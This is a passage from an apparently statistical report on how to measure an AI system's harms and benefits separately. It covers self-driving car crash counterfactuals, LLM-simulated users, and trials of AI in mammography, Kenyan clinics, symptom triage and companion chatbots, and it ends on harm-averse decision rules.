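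IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police. This is evidence that the cars have a large net benefit, but it doesn't show how many of their crashes a human driver would have avoided.

The result of a replay also depends on when the two versions of events separate. In the Chandler study, the modelled human starts with the Waymo car's speed and position just before the emergency. Scanlon and colleagues chose this to isolate the emergency response, so the comparison leaves out any difference in how the human and the Waymo car would have approached the danger.

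Whether an action counts as a benefit or a harm can depend on when the comparison starts. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. By that comparison, the car benefited the child. But according to the notice from the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), the crash happened near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. A careful person might have been driving more slowly before the child appeared, so a comparison that starts earlier could show a harm instead.

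In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a new model of a careful driver that can also anticipate danger and slow down beforehand. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The researchers adjusted their model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third without changing the settings. That is a fair test of whether the model reacts to other vehicles as people do, but none of the three emergencies involved a child near a school.

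The simulation must also assume how everyone else would have behaved. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that other road users might have acted differently, and suggests giving probabilities for a range of responses instead of one answer. The reconstruction that the simulation starts from is also uncertain. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, treats reconstructed movements as scenarios consistent with the crash reports, not as measurements. An unrealistic driver model can also make a dangerous situation look safe. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated a leading car braking suddenly and found no collisions with the standard model of the following driver, because that model keeps unrealistically large gaps. The results became realistic only when the simulated drivers varied from timid to aggressive.

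### Language models as simulated users

Human behaviour is even harder to model in a conversation than on a road. Many developers now test AI agents on language models that simulate users. They can have a simulated user talk to one version of an assistant, erase its memory of the conversation, and have it talk to another version from the same starting point. This gives both outcomes for the same simulated user, but they are useful only if real users would respond the same way.

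*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people playing customers on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The same AI agent served all 451 people and 31 simulators. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

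The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. GPT-4o wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people, and was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also tended to volunteer account details that a real customer would give only when asked. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the most common mistakes by simulated users barely affect the agent's score, so developers may not notice them.

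Better models may not solve this soon. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users, except within OpenAI's GPT series, though the models tested are no longer the newest. When the researchers told one simulator how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of humans scored about 93 when compared with each other.

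The errors also differ between tasks and between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, and changing the simulator moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. They were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so an analyst who relied on the simulators could miss harm to those users in particular.

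Simulators can still be good enough for ranking assistants. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which simulators with user profiles ranked assistants much as people did, although only for maths tutoring and document writing. Errors that affect two assistants equally cancel out in a ranking or a net effect.

A simulation can get the net effect right and still underestimate harm. Suppose a new assistant gives half of its real users 15 points more than the old one would, and the other half 5 points less. The net effect is +5 points per user, and the expected harm is 2.5 points. If every simulated user gains 5 points, the simulated net effect is correct but the estimated harm is zero. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators are more uniform than people, so this kind of error is likely.

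Simulated users are also poor judges of how well a conversation went. GPT-5.1 rated conversations more favourably than the participants did, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale. Of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic scoring marked as failures, people considered 71% successful. An estimate of harm based on either measure could be wrong even if the simulated conversation perfectly matched a real one.

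A developer can check a simulator by running a trial with real users and comparing the distribution of outcomes under each action with the simulator's. A mismatch shows that the simulator is wrong, but its harm figure could be wrong even if the distributions match, because the trial can't show what would have happened to the same person under the other action. Until there is a way to check that, simulated users are more useful for finding conversations where an assistant might do harm, which the developer can then test with people.

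## Trials of AI systems with users

A randomised trial with real users can estimate an AI system's net effect without a model of how people behave. Because researchers observe each person under only one action, they can only put bounds on harm and benefit separately. Recent trials have measured missed cancers, failed treatments, poor medical decisions and loneliness.

### Breast cancer screening

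*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard procedure and was the default action. With AI, a system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

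| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |

An interval cancer is one that screening misses and that is found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The trial mainly tested whether AI raised the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed the test, but the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

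If we treat the cancers in the two arms as comparable, the earlier bounds apply. Radiologists using AI missed 19.5% of cancers. Standard reading might have caught anywhere from none to all of those, so between 0 and 19.5% of cancers would be missed only with AI. The share found only with AI is larger by the net gain of 6.7 points, so it lies between 6.7% and 26.2%. The upper bound on cancers missed only with AI falls to 0.738 × 0.195 = 14.4% if cancers that standard reading finds are at least as likely as other cancers to be found with AI. That is plausible, because a large, obvious tumour is easy to see either way.

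Randomisation made the women in the two arms comparable, but it did not make the cancers in these percentages comparable, because a cancer is counted only if somebody finds it and AI affects which cancers get found. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 6.8 in the other. With the arm sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 40.

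The control arm probably contained similar cancers that nobody had found by the end of follow-up. Some of the extra cancers in the AI arm may also have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The table shows how the bounds change if we attribute all the extra cancers to one explanation or the other.

| Assumption about the extra cancers | Found with AI | Found without AI | Missed only with AI | Found only with AI |
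|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (arms treated as comparable) | 80.5% | 73.8% | 0 to 19.5% | 6.7% to 26.2% |
| Control arm had as many, still hidden | 80% | 63% | 0 to 20% | 18% to 37% |
| All overdiagnosed, so left out | 77% | 74% | 0 to 23% | 3% to 26% |

In the last row, AI also led to about 1.2 unnecessary diagnoses per 1,000 women, and treating those women would harm them. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so we can't tell from it which row is closest to the truth.

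Counting women instead of cancers avoids the problem. Out of every 1,000 women, AI caused between 0 and 1.55 to have an interval cancer and kept between 0.21 and 1.76 from having one. These ranges ignore sampling error. Similarly, in each arm, 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. AI may have caused none of the false alarms in its arm, or it may have caused all of them and prevented just as many others.

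The protocol specified in advance comparisons by age, breast density and type of cancer. AI raised the share of cancers found at every age and density. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that the share rose from 60% to 71.1% in women with extremely dense breasts. The share didn't rise for in-situ cancers, which haven't yet spread into surrounding tissue. None of these comparisons shows a group that did worse with AI, so they don't raise the lower bound on harm above zero.

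### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

In much of Kenya, patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The clinic company Penda Health gave some of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and red means it has detected a serious problem.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. The default action was a visit using the same electronic records with the AI tool switched off. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

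Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this estimate as a "23% decrease in treatment failures".

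The two results probably differ because the arms were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, and another contributed 90 with and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the tool's users saw most of the patients, the raw failure rate will be higher with the tool even if the tool has no effect. The researchers planned to rely on the adjusted estimate, which is more credible but, unlike the raw counts, depends on a statistical model.

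The choice between them changes the bounds. The second row of the table subtracts the adjusted estimate of five failures per 1,000 patients from the failure rate without the tool.

| | Failures per 1,000 without AI | Failures per 1,000 with AI | Caused by AI | Prevented by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1.5 to 21.7 | 0 to 20.2 |
| Adjusted estimate | 20.2 | 15.2 | 0 to 15.2 | 5 to 20.2 |

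The interval for the net effect runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so sampling error matters as much as the choice of row. The difference of 1.5 per 1,000 in the raw counts is well within what chance would produce, so it doesn't prove harm.

Planned comparisons showed no sign that the tool's effect varied with patients' age, their condition or the time of the visit. One secondary result went against the tool, as clinical officers identified 50% of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes with it and 54% without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had moved some patients from the "at risk" group to the diagnosed group, but the trial counted 32 diagnosed patients with the tool and 33 without, which doesn't obviously support this. The difference in at-risk patients could easily be chance, because it was one of many secondary outcomes and the researchers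 didn't correct for testing so many.

Doctors on an expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red signals and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This figure doesn't measure how often the advice hurt patients, because clinical officers followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases. One officer told Michigan Public that a yellow signal led her to find a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A wrong green signal is much harder to notice, because the patient goes home. Users' stories will therefore tend to include more of the benefit than of the harm.

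An earlier study at the same company shows why the choice of outcome matters. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits. Yet 3.8% of their patients later said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply error rates of about 29% with the tool and 35% without it, so many errors evidently made little difference to how patients felt. The rates also mean that the tool might have caused a diagnostic error in up to 29% of visits while preventing errors in even more.

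### Medical advice for the public

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 600 people in Germany without medical training read a description of a real patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. They were then randomly assigned to see advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. No group chose twice without advice, so the default action is each person's own first choice, and some changes may just be second thoughts.

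The share of people who were right rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among those who saw Ada's advice. Among those who saw ChatGPT's, it went from 54.8% to 54.2%, which looks like no effect. The next table gives the ChatGPT results as numbers of people.

| Right choice | People | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 22 | 15 | 20 |
| See a doctor | 154 | 129 | 132 |
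| Self-care | 123 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 299 | 164 | 162 |

At least 10 people must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one, all of them in cases that needed only self-care. At least 8 others switched from wrong to right. Only 50 people changed their answer at all, and two more were spoiled than corrected, so at most 26 answers were spoiled and 24 corrected. The probability of harm is therefore between 3.3% and 8.7%, and the probability of benefit is between 2.7% and 8.0%. (The paper also reports that 38 people switched to the right answer after correct advice from ChatGPT. That can't be right, since 40 others would then have had to switch the other way.)

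Counting every mistake as equally bad is misleading here, because someone who misses an emergency may die, while an unnecessary doctor's visit wastes an afternoon. If the five extra people who recognised an emergency reflect a real effect, ChatGPT's advice probably did more good than harm. But with only 22 people in that row, the gain could be chance (p = 0.13), whereas the loss in self-care cases is very unlikely to be (p < 0.001). The paper's primary outcome was accuracy over all cases, so the breakdown is best treated as exploratory.

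Participants also read about somebody else's symptoms, and the researchers wrote the question to ChatGPT for them. A frightened person typing their own question might leave out the most important symptom.

Other trials suggest that how a system gives advice changes the result. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 adults faced four scenarios designed to trigger common errors of judgement. One group had no AI, and the others had to click for advice, saw it automatically, or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. Whether AI reduced the errors depended on its design and the type of error.

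### Loneliness and wellbeing

Trials of companion chatbots show how much the measured effect depends on what the control group does. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Compared with playing word games, using Replika had no significant effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships.

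That still allows for a lot of harm and benefit. Gains and losses can cancel out, and with about 90 people in each arm, a simple comparison of final scores would miss an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants whether their daily task had helped or harmed their social lives, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. They calculated the average rating and the average distance from neutral in either direction. In principle, those two numbers can separate harm from benefit, because the first is benefit minus harm and the second is benefit plus harm. For example, if the average rating were 0.6 above neutral and the average distance were 1.0, the benefit would be 0.8 and the harm 0.2. However, these estimates would only cover the effects people believe they experienced, and nobody knows how sociable they would have been without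 the chatbot.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported social effects further from neutral, as the researchers had predicted before the study. These effects could be in either direction, so the result doesn't show that these users did worse. Although the researchers planned the analysis in advance, it doesn't establish causation, because they didn't randomise how humanlike Replika seemed to each person.

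*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or to speak with one of two voices, and to discuss a particular kind of topic. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

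In the trial, people who used the neutral voice ended 0.04 points lower on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale than people who typed, after adjustment for daily time spent with the chatbot. Voice users chatted for longer, possibly because of the voice, so the adjustment may remove part of its effect.

We can still use the figure to roughly estimate the harm. Participants' loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77. If final scores were normally distributed with that standard deviation in both arms, the expected harm of switching from text to voice could be from 0 to 0.59 points. Loneliness at the start strongly predicts loneliness at the end, so using it as context lowers the maximum to about 0.27. The expected benefit is then between 0.04 and 0.31. The net effect is tiny, but the expected harm could be several times as large.

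The trial's most alarming finding is that heavy users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But people chose how much to use it beyond the required five minutes a day, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. Fang and colleagues also report worse outcomes for people who had used companion chatbots before and for people who tend to avoid their emotions. They label these analyses exploratory and call for controlled experiments to test the findings.

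Exploratory subgroup results need caution because a researcher who runs 20 independent tests where no real differences exist has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot reduced people's distress after a breakup more than filling in questionnaires did. The analyses planned in advance mostly found no difference in who benefited. Only the exploratory analyses suggested differences by sex and age.

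Results also vary between products and uses. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, found that a wellbeing app called Flourish improved people's mood and reduced their loneliness. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues found that 75% of people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o reported following its advice, but that the advice didn't improve their wellbeing.

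### Sample sizes for rare harms

For a common outcome such as diagnostic error, the main obstacle to estimating harm is that nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. For a rare one, the main obstacle is the number of people. A standard formula gives the number needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

people per arm = 7.85 × {p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)} / (p₁ − p₀)²

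p₀ and p₁ are the rates of the bad outcome under the default and with the AI system. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people has a mental health crisis in a given month without a chatbot and 2 in 10,000 do with one. The numerator is about 0.0003 and the denominator is 0.0001², so the trial needs about 235,000 people in each arm. The table compares this with other cases.

| Outcome | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | People per arm |
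|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, high-risk users only | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure in Kenya | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Hospitalisation or death in Kenya | 0.365% | 0.281% | 72,000 |
| Crisis, all users, rate doubles | 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |
| Crisis, all users, rate rises by a tenth | 0.01% | 0.011% | 16.5 million |

The third row assumes that the tool cuts hospitalisations and deaths by 23%, which implies a trial of about 144,000 people in total. One of the Kenyan trial's researchers told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take a similar number, 139,000. In the Kenyan trial, only 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it were hospitalised or died. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, a halving of treatment failures. They also allowed for 50% more patients because patients of the same clinical officer tend to have similar outcomes,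 whereas the formula assumes that patients are independent.

The paper describes the tool as safe because reviewers attributed none of the serious events to it. But when a trial observes no cases of a harm among n people, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With 4,693 patients, that is about 1 in 1,560, even if the reviewers would have recognised every case. Penda's clinics see over 1,000 patients a day, so a harm at that rate would affect more than 230 people a year. The paper also warns that the lack of a difference between the arms isn't evidence of equal safety.

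A large chatbot company has enough users to run the trial of 470,000 people, but it usually can't see who ends up in hospital. A trial that recruits only high-risk users needs far fewer people, as the first row shows, but its result may not apply to everyone else. It would also need a way to stop early if the chatbot turned out to be dangerous.

If the trial found crisis rates of 1 in 10,000 without the chatbot and 2 in 10,000 with it, the earlier bounds would imply that the chatbot causes between 1 and 2 crises per 10,000 users.

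### Slow effects, other people and old models

The Kenyan trial followed patients for 14 days, and the two companion and chatbot trials lasted three and four weeks. Trials this short would detect little of any harm that builds up over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing.

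However, nobody randomised who kept using the service, and only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, but it can't replace the missing answers. If 10% of those who answered had got much worse, the share among all 1,182 could be anything from 4%, if nobody who dropped out had got much worse, to 67%, if all of them had.

Using AI may also gradually change doctors' skills. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, a later trial comparing AI with unaided doctors would make AI look better, because AI had made the unaided doctors worse. Korom and colleagues, however, found that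 the share of visits with an initial red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinical officers with the tool, which suggests that they were learning from it.

Trials also leave out effects on people who don't use the system. In Kopka and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's advice led 39 participants to choose more urgent care and 11 to choose less urgent care. If millions of users responded in the same way, other patients would wait longer, but a trial that only scores users' decisions would not measure this delay. A companion chatbot could similarly make a user's family lonelier even if the user is content. In Kenya, clinical officers in both arms worked in the same buildings, so those with the tool could share what they learned from it with those without it. This would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

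The longer a trial runs, the older the AI system is by the time the results are published. The Swedish trial recruited women in 2021 and 2022, but Gommers and colleagues didn't publish the results on interval cancers until 2026, partly because those cancers can take two years to appear. The Kenyan trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025 and was published about a year later. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and have stronger safeguards, and they call their result a benchmark for its time. A better model could still do more harm if clinicians trusted it more and checked it less. A company can reduce the delay by continuing to randomly assign a small share of users to the default action after launch, and comparing them with the other users again whenever it changes the model.

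## Using the estimates to choose actions

Once a company has estimates of expected harm and benefit, it has to decide what its system should do. The simplest rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. This rule counts a point of harm exactly as heavily as a point of benefit, so it is indifferent between an action that helps a few people a little and one that helps many and hurts almost as many. Richens and colleagues propose a rule that isn't indifferent. They replace utility with harm-penalised utility:

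V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ × h(a, x, y)

Here h is the harm of the action given its outcome, and λ is the decision-maker's harm aversion. To see what λ does, take the average over outcomes and use the fact that expected utility equals the default's expected utility plus expected benefit minus expected harm:

E[V | a, x] = E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) × E[h | a, x]

The first term is the same for every action, so only the other two affect the choice. An action that causes one more unit of harm must produce 1 + λ more units of benefit to justify it. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary expected utility, while λ = 2 makes harm count three times as much as benefit.

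Giving all eight students in the first table a solution has an expected benefit of 7.5 points and an expected harm of 2.5, so it is better than giving them all a hint only if λ is below 2. Of the two treatments with the same recovery rate, treatment 1 is better for any positive λ because it harms nobody.

### Three ways to manage Alice's money

In the earlier investment example, Alice puts in $80 and expects a return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. It can also multiply the investment, and therefore her return, by any number K from 0 to 20. The default is to leave the investment alone. Richens and colleagues compare three assistants that score these options differently.

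| Assistant | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Return-maximising | Average return | Multiplies the investment by 20 |
| Variance-averse | Average return − λ × variance | Multiplies by 1/(200λ), up to 20, if λ is below 0.0031, and otherwise cancels |
| Harm-averse | Average return − λ × expected harm | Multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 11.9, and otherwise makes the trade |

The variance-averse assistant never makes the trade, which doesn't reduce the variance. At λ = 0.003, the trade and cancelling both score 80, while multiplying the investment by 1.67 scores 83. Multiplying beats the trade by more when λ is lower, and cancelling beats the trade when λ is higher.

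The harm-averse assistant counts a loss as harm only if Alice would have avoided it under the default. Multiplying her investment by 20 has an expected benefit of about $2,058 and an expected harm of about $158, because it magnifies her losses when the investment loses money. The trade has a benefit of $10 and no harm. Compared with the trade, the multiplied investment adds about $12.90 of benefit for each dollar of harm, so the assistant prefers it unless λ exceeds 11.9.

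That threshold is uncomfortably high, because an assistant with λ = 5 counts harm six times as heavily as benefit and still exposes Alice to a 16% chance of losing money, with an average loss of over $1,000 when it happens. The problem is the example's utility function, which treats every dollar as equally valuable. If a $1,000 loss would ruin Alice, her utility function should assign that loss a correspondingly large drop in utility. Harm aversion deals with who caused a loss, and is a poor substitute for a utility scale that reflects how bad the loss is.

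### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues apply the rule to the aripiprazole model described earlier, which predicts how much a daily dose improves the symptoms of patients with schizoaffective disorder. The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. They also report that a dose below 19.3 mg can reduce harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. That dose is about 16.3 mg. The results in the table come from applying the earlier formula for expected harm to the model's published parameters, and are in points on the symptom scale.

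| Daily dose | Average improvement | Expected harm compared with no drug |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0052 |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 |

The example shows that harm can rise steeply near the dose with the largest effect, where the effect hardly changes. But the harm is tiny at all three doses. Even at 19.3 mg, it is about a two-thousandth of the benefit, which is why λ has to be so large to move the dose by 2 mg. Richens and colleagues argue that a large λ is justified because medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

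The harm figures depend on the model's untestable assumption that a patient's noise is the same at every dose. If the noise were instead independent at each dose, with a standard deviation of 10 points, expected harm at 19.3 mg would be about 2.1 points, roughly 400 times as high, and a decision-maker with λ = 100 would prescribe nothing. The model's remaining variation comes from a meta-analysis, where such terms usually describe differences between trials, and patients probably differ from one another more than trials do.

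### Objectives that use only outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, avoid causal models by training a system on a reward with a well-chosen penalty for bad outcomes. Their theorem covers any objective that is the average of some score J(a, x, y), which depends on the action, the context and the outcome that actually occurs. Such objectives include expected utility and reward models learned from users' feedback.

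An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. By the theorem, for any such J, the relation between actions and outcomes can change in a way that makes J select a strictly harmful action, even if the system retrains on data from the changed environment. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, and the user must care enough about outcomes that no action is certain to be better than another, whatever their outcomes. Harm-penalised utility never selects a strictly harmful action when λ is positive, because the alternative would score higher.

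The proof constructs environments with the same outcome data but different harm. The table shows two worlds in which half of all patients recover untreated, and 80% recover with either drug A or drug B.

| Out of 100 patients | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Saves 30, kills none | Saves 40, kills 10 |
| Drug B | Saves 40, kills 10 | Saves 30, kills none |

In World 1, a developer could make the system safe by scoring deaths after drug B worse than deaths after drug A. But the actions, contexts and outcomes have the same distribution in World 2, so with the same objective the system would still choose drug A, even though drug A is the one that kills people there. An objective that scores drug B higher leads to the wrong choice in World 1, and one that scores the drugs equally allows the wrong choice in both worlds.

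The proof depends on restricting the system to a choice between particular actions. A system that always took the default would do no one any good, but it would never be strictly harmful, because the default does no harm compared with itself.

A more important limit of the theorem is that a harm-averse system can't tell from outcome data whether it is in World 1 or World 2 either. It makes the right choice only if somebody supplies the correct causal model, and retraining on more outcomes would not reveal that the model had become wrong. The theorem shows that a score based on outcomes leaves out information, but not where a deployed system would get it. In this example, doctors might supply some of it by recording which deaths followed an allergic reaction, although they still wouldn't know which of those patients would have recovered untreated.

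### Deciding from bounds

Without a trusted causal model, a decision-maker has only bounds on harm. These can still be enough. Let T be the net effect of an action and H its expected harm. The action beats the default if T − λH is positive, so

- if the upper bound on H is below T/λ, take the action
- if the lower bound on H is above T/λ, stay with the default
- otherwise, the data don't settle the question.

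In the invented drug trial where 49% of patients recover with the drug and 21% without it, T is 0.28 and harm is between 0 and 0.21. The drug is therefore clearly worth giving if λ is below 0.28/0.21 = 1.33, meaning that harm counts less than 2.33 times as heavily as benefit. No value of λ makes it clearly right to withhold the drug, because the drug may harm nobody. The next table shows how much more the doctor can conclude with more information, including the records of patients' choices that Watson and Beckers invented for this trial.

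| What the doctor knows or assumes | Highest possible harm | The drug is clearly worth giving if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results only | 0.21 | 1.33 |
| Trial results and records | 0.16 | 1.75 |
| The same, and the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 0.115 | 2.4 |
| The drug makes nobody worse off | 0 | Any value |

Real trials often support much less. In the Kenyan trial of decision support, the adjusted estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the tool could have caused up to 15.2 failures per 1,000. On these figures, the tool is clearly worth using only if λ is below 0.33, even before allowing for sampling error.

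Bounds are also less useful for choosing between two actions when neither is the default. Drugs A and B each have a harm between 0 and 0.2, so both are better than no treatment if λ is below 1.5. But the bounds are identical, so they give no reason to prefer one drug over the other.

### Minimising regret

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) develops rules for choosing an action when the data don't settle the question and outcomes have two values. A decision-maker can assign a utility gain to saving a person who would otherwise have had a bad outcome, and a larger loss to causing a bad outcome that wouldn't have happened. If the gain is 1, the loss is 1 + λ, and treatment itself causes no loss of utility, the value of treating someone instead of leaving them untreated is T − λH, as before.

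Their rules minimise the worst possible shortfall compared with some other policy. If that policy is never to treat anyone, the rule is very cautious. It uses the highest possible harm, which gives the limit of 1.33 for the drug. A less cautious rule compares the decision with what someone who knew the true harm would have done, and minimises the worst possible shortfall from that, called regret. The table shows both rules for the drug.

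| λ | Value of giving the drug | Worst regret from giving it | Worst regret from withholding it | Cautious rule | Minimax-regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 to 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | Give | Give |
| 2 | −0.14 to 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 | Withhold | Give |
| 3 | −0.35 to 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 | Withhold | Withhold |

At λ = 2, giving the drug loses 0.14 per patient if harm is as high as it could be, but withholding it forgoes 0.28 if harm is zero. The minimax-regret rule picks the smaller of these two worst cases. It amounts to using the midpoint of the bounds on harm:

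act if T ≥ λ × (lower bound + upper bound)/2

This means giving the drug if λ is at most 2.67, twice the limit under the cautious rule. The midpoint balances two possible mistakes without any assumption about which is more likely, and is not a best guess at the harm.

A third option is to compare with treating everybody. The rule then gives the drug whatever the value of λ, because withholding it would lose 0.28 per patient if it harmed nobody. So with λ = 2 and the same trial, the rule can justify both keeping a drug that everyone already takes and refusing to introduce it, depending on the comparison chosen. A company could exploit this by comparing new features with whichever policy favours release.

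Ben-Michael and colleagues consider only policies that treat everyone in a given context alike, but they note that randomising can reduce the worst regret. At λ = 2, giving the drug to a random two-thirds of patients lowers it from 0.14 to 0.093. Many people would dislike a doctor who did this, but online platforms already randomise features. Randomising would also produce data on whether the effect was changing.

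### Catheters in intensive care

Ben-Michael and colleagues apply these rules to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the artery leading to the lungs to help with diagnosis. Their data cover 5,735 intensive care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, they estimate that the procedure raises the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The procedure may still save some patients by leading to better treatment.

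They first look for a simple policy based on a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order. When harm and benefit count equally, the policy uses the catheter only for patients who have no such order and whose chance of survival is below 50%. As the weight on harm rises towards twice the weight on benefit, the cautious rule lowers this cut-off until nobody gets a catheter, while the minimax-regret rule changes less.

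They then fit decision trees that use up to ten clinical measurements. A tree that uses the catheter on almost everyone could kill up to 30% of patients who would otherwise have lived, while one that uses it on almost no one could fail to save up to 25%. The tree that weighs harm and benefit equally could harm up to 6% and fail to save more than 18%. It also has lower estimated mortality than the trees at either extreme, so weighing harm much more heavily than benefit would lead to more deaths overall.

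These two are worst cases, not forecasts. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to get the catheter. If doctors chose it for patients who were sicker in ways nobody recorded, the estimated rise in deaths is too high and all the policies use it too rarely.

### Harm aversion over a sequence of decisions

A tutor or a chatbot makes many decisions about the same person, and each one affects the situation in which it makes the next. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning such sequences of decisions from rewards. Li and colleagues adapt it by subtracting a penalty for harm at every step:

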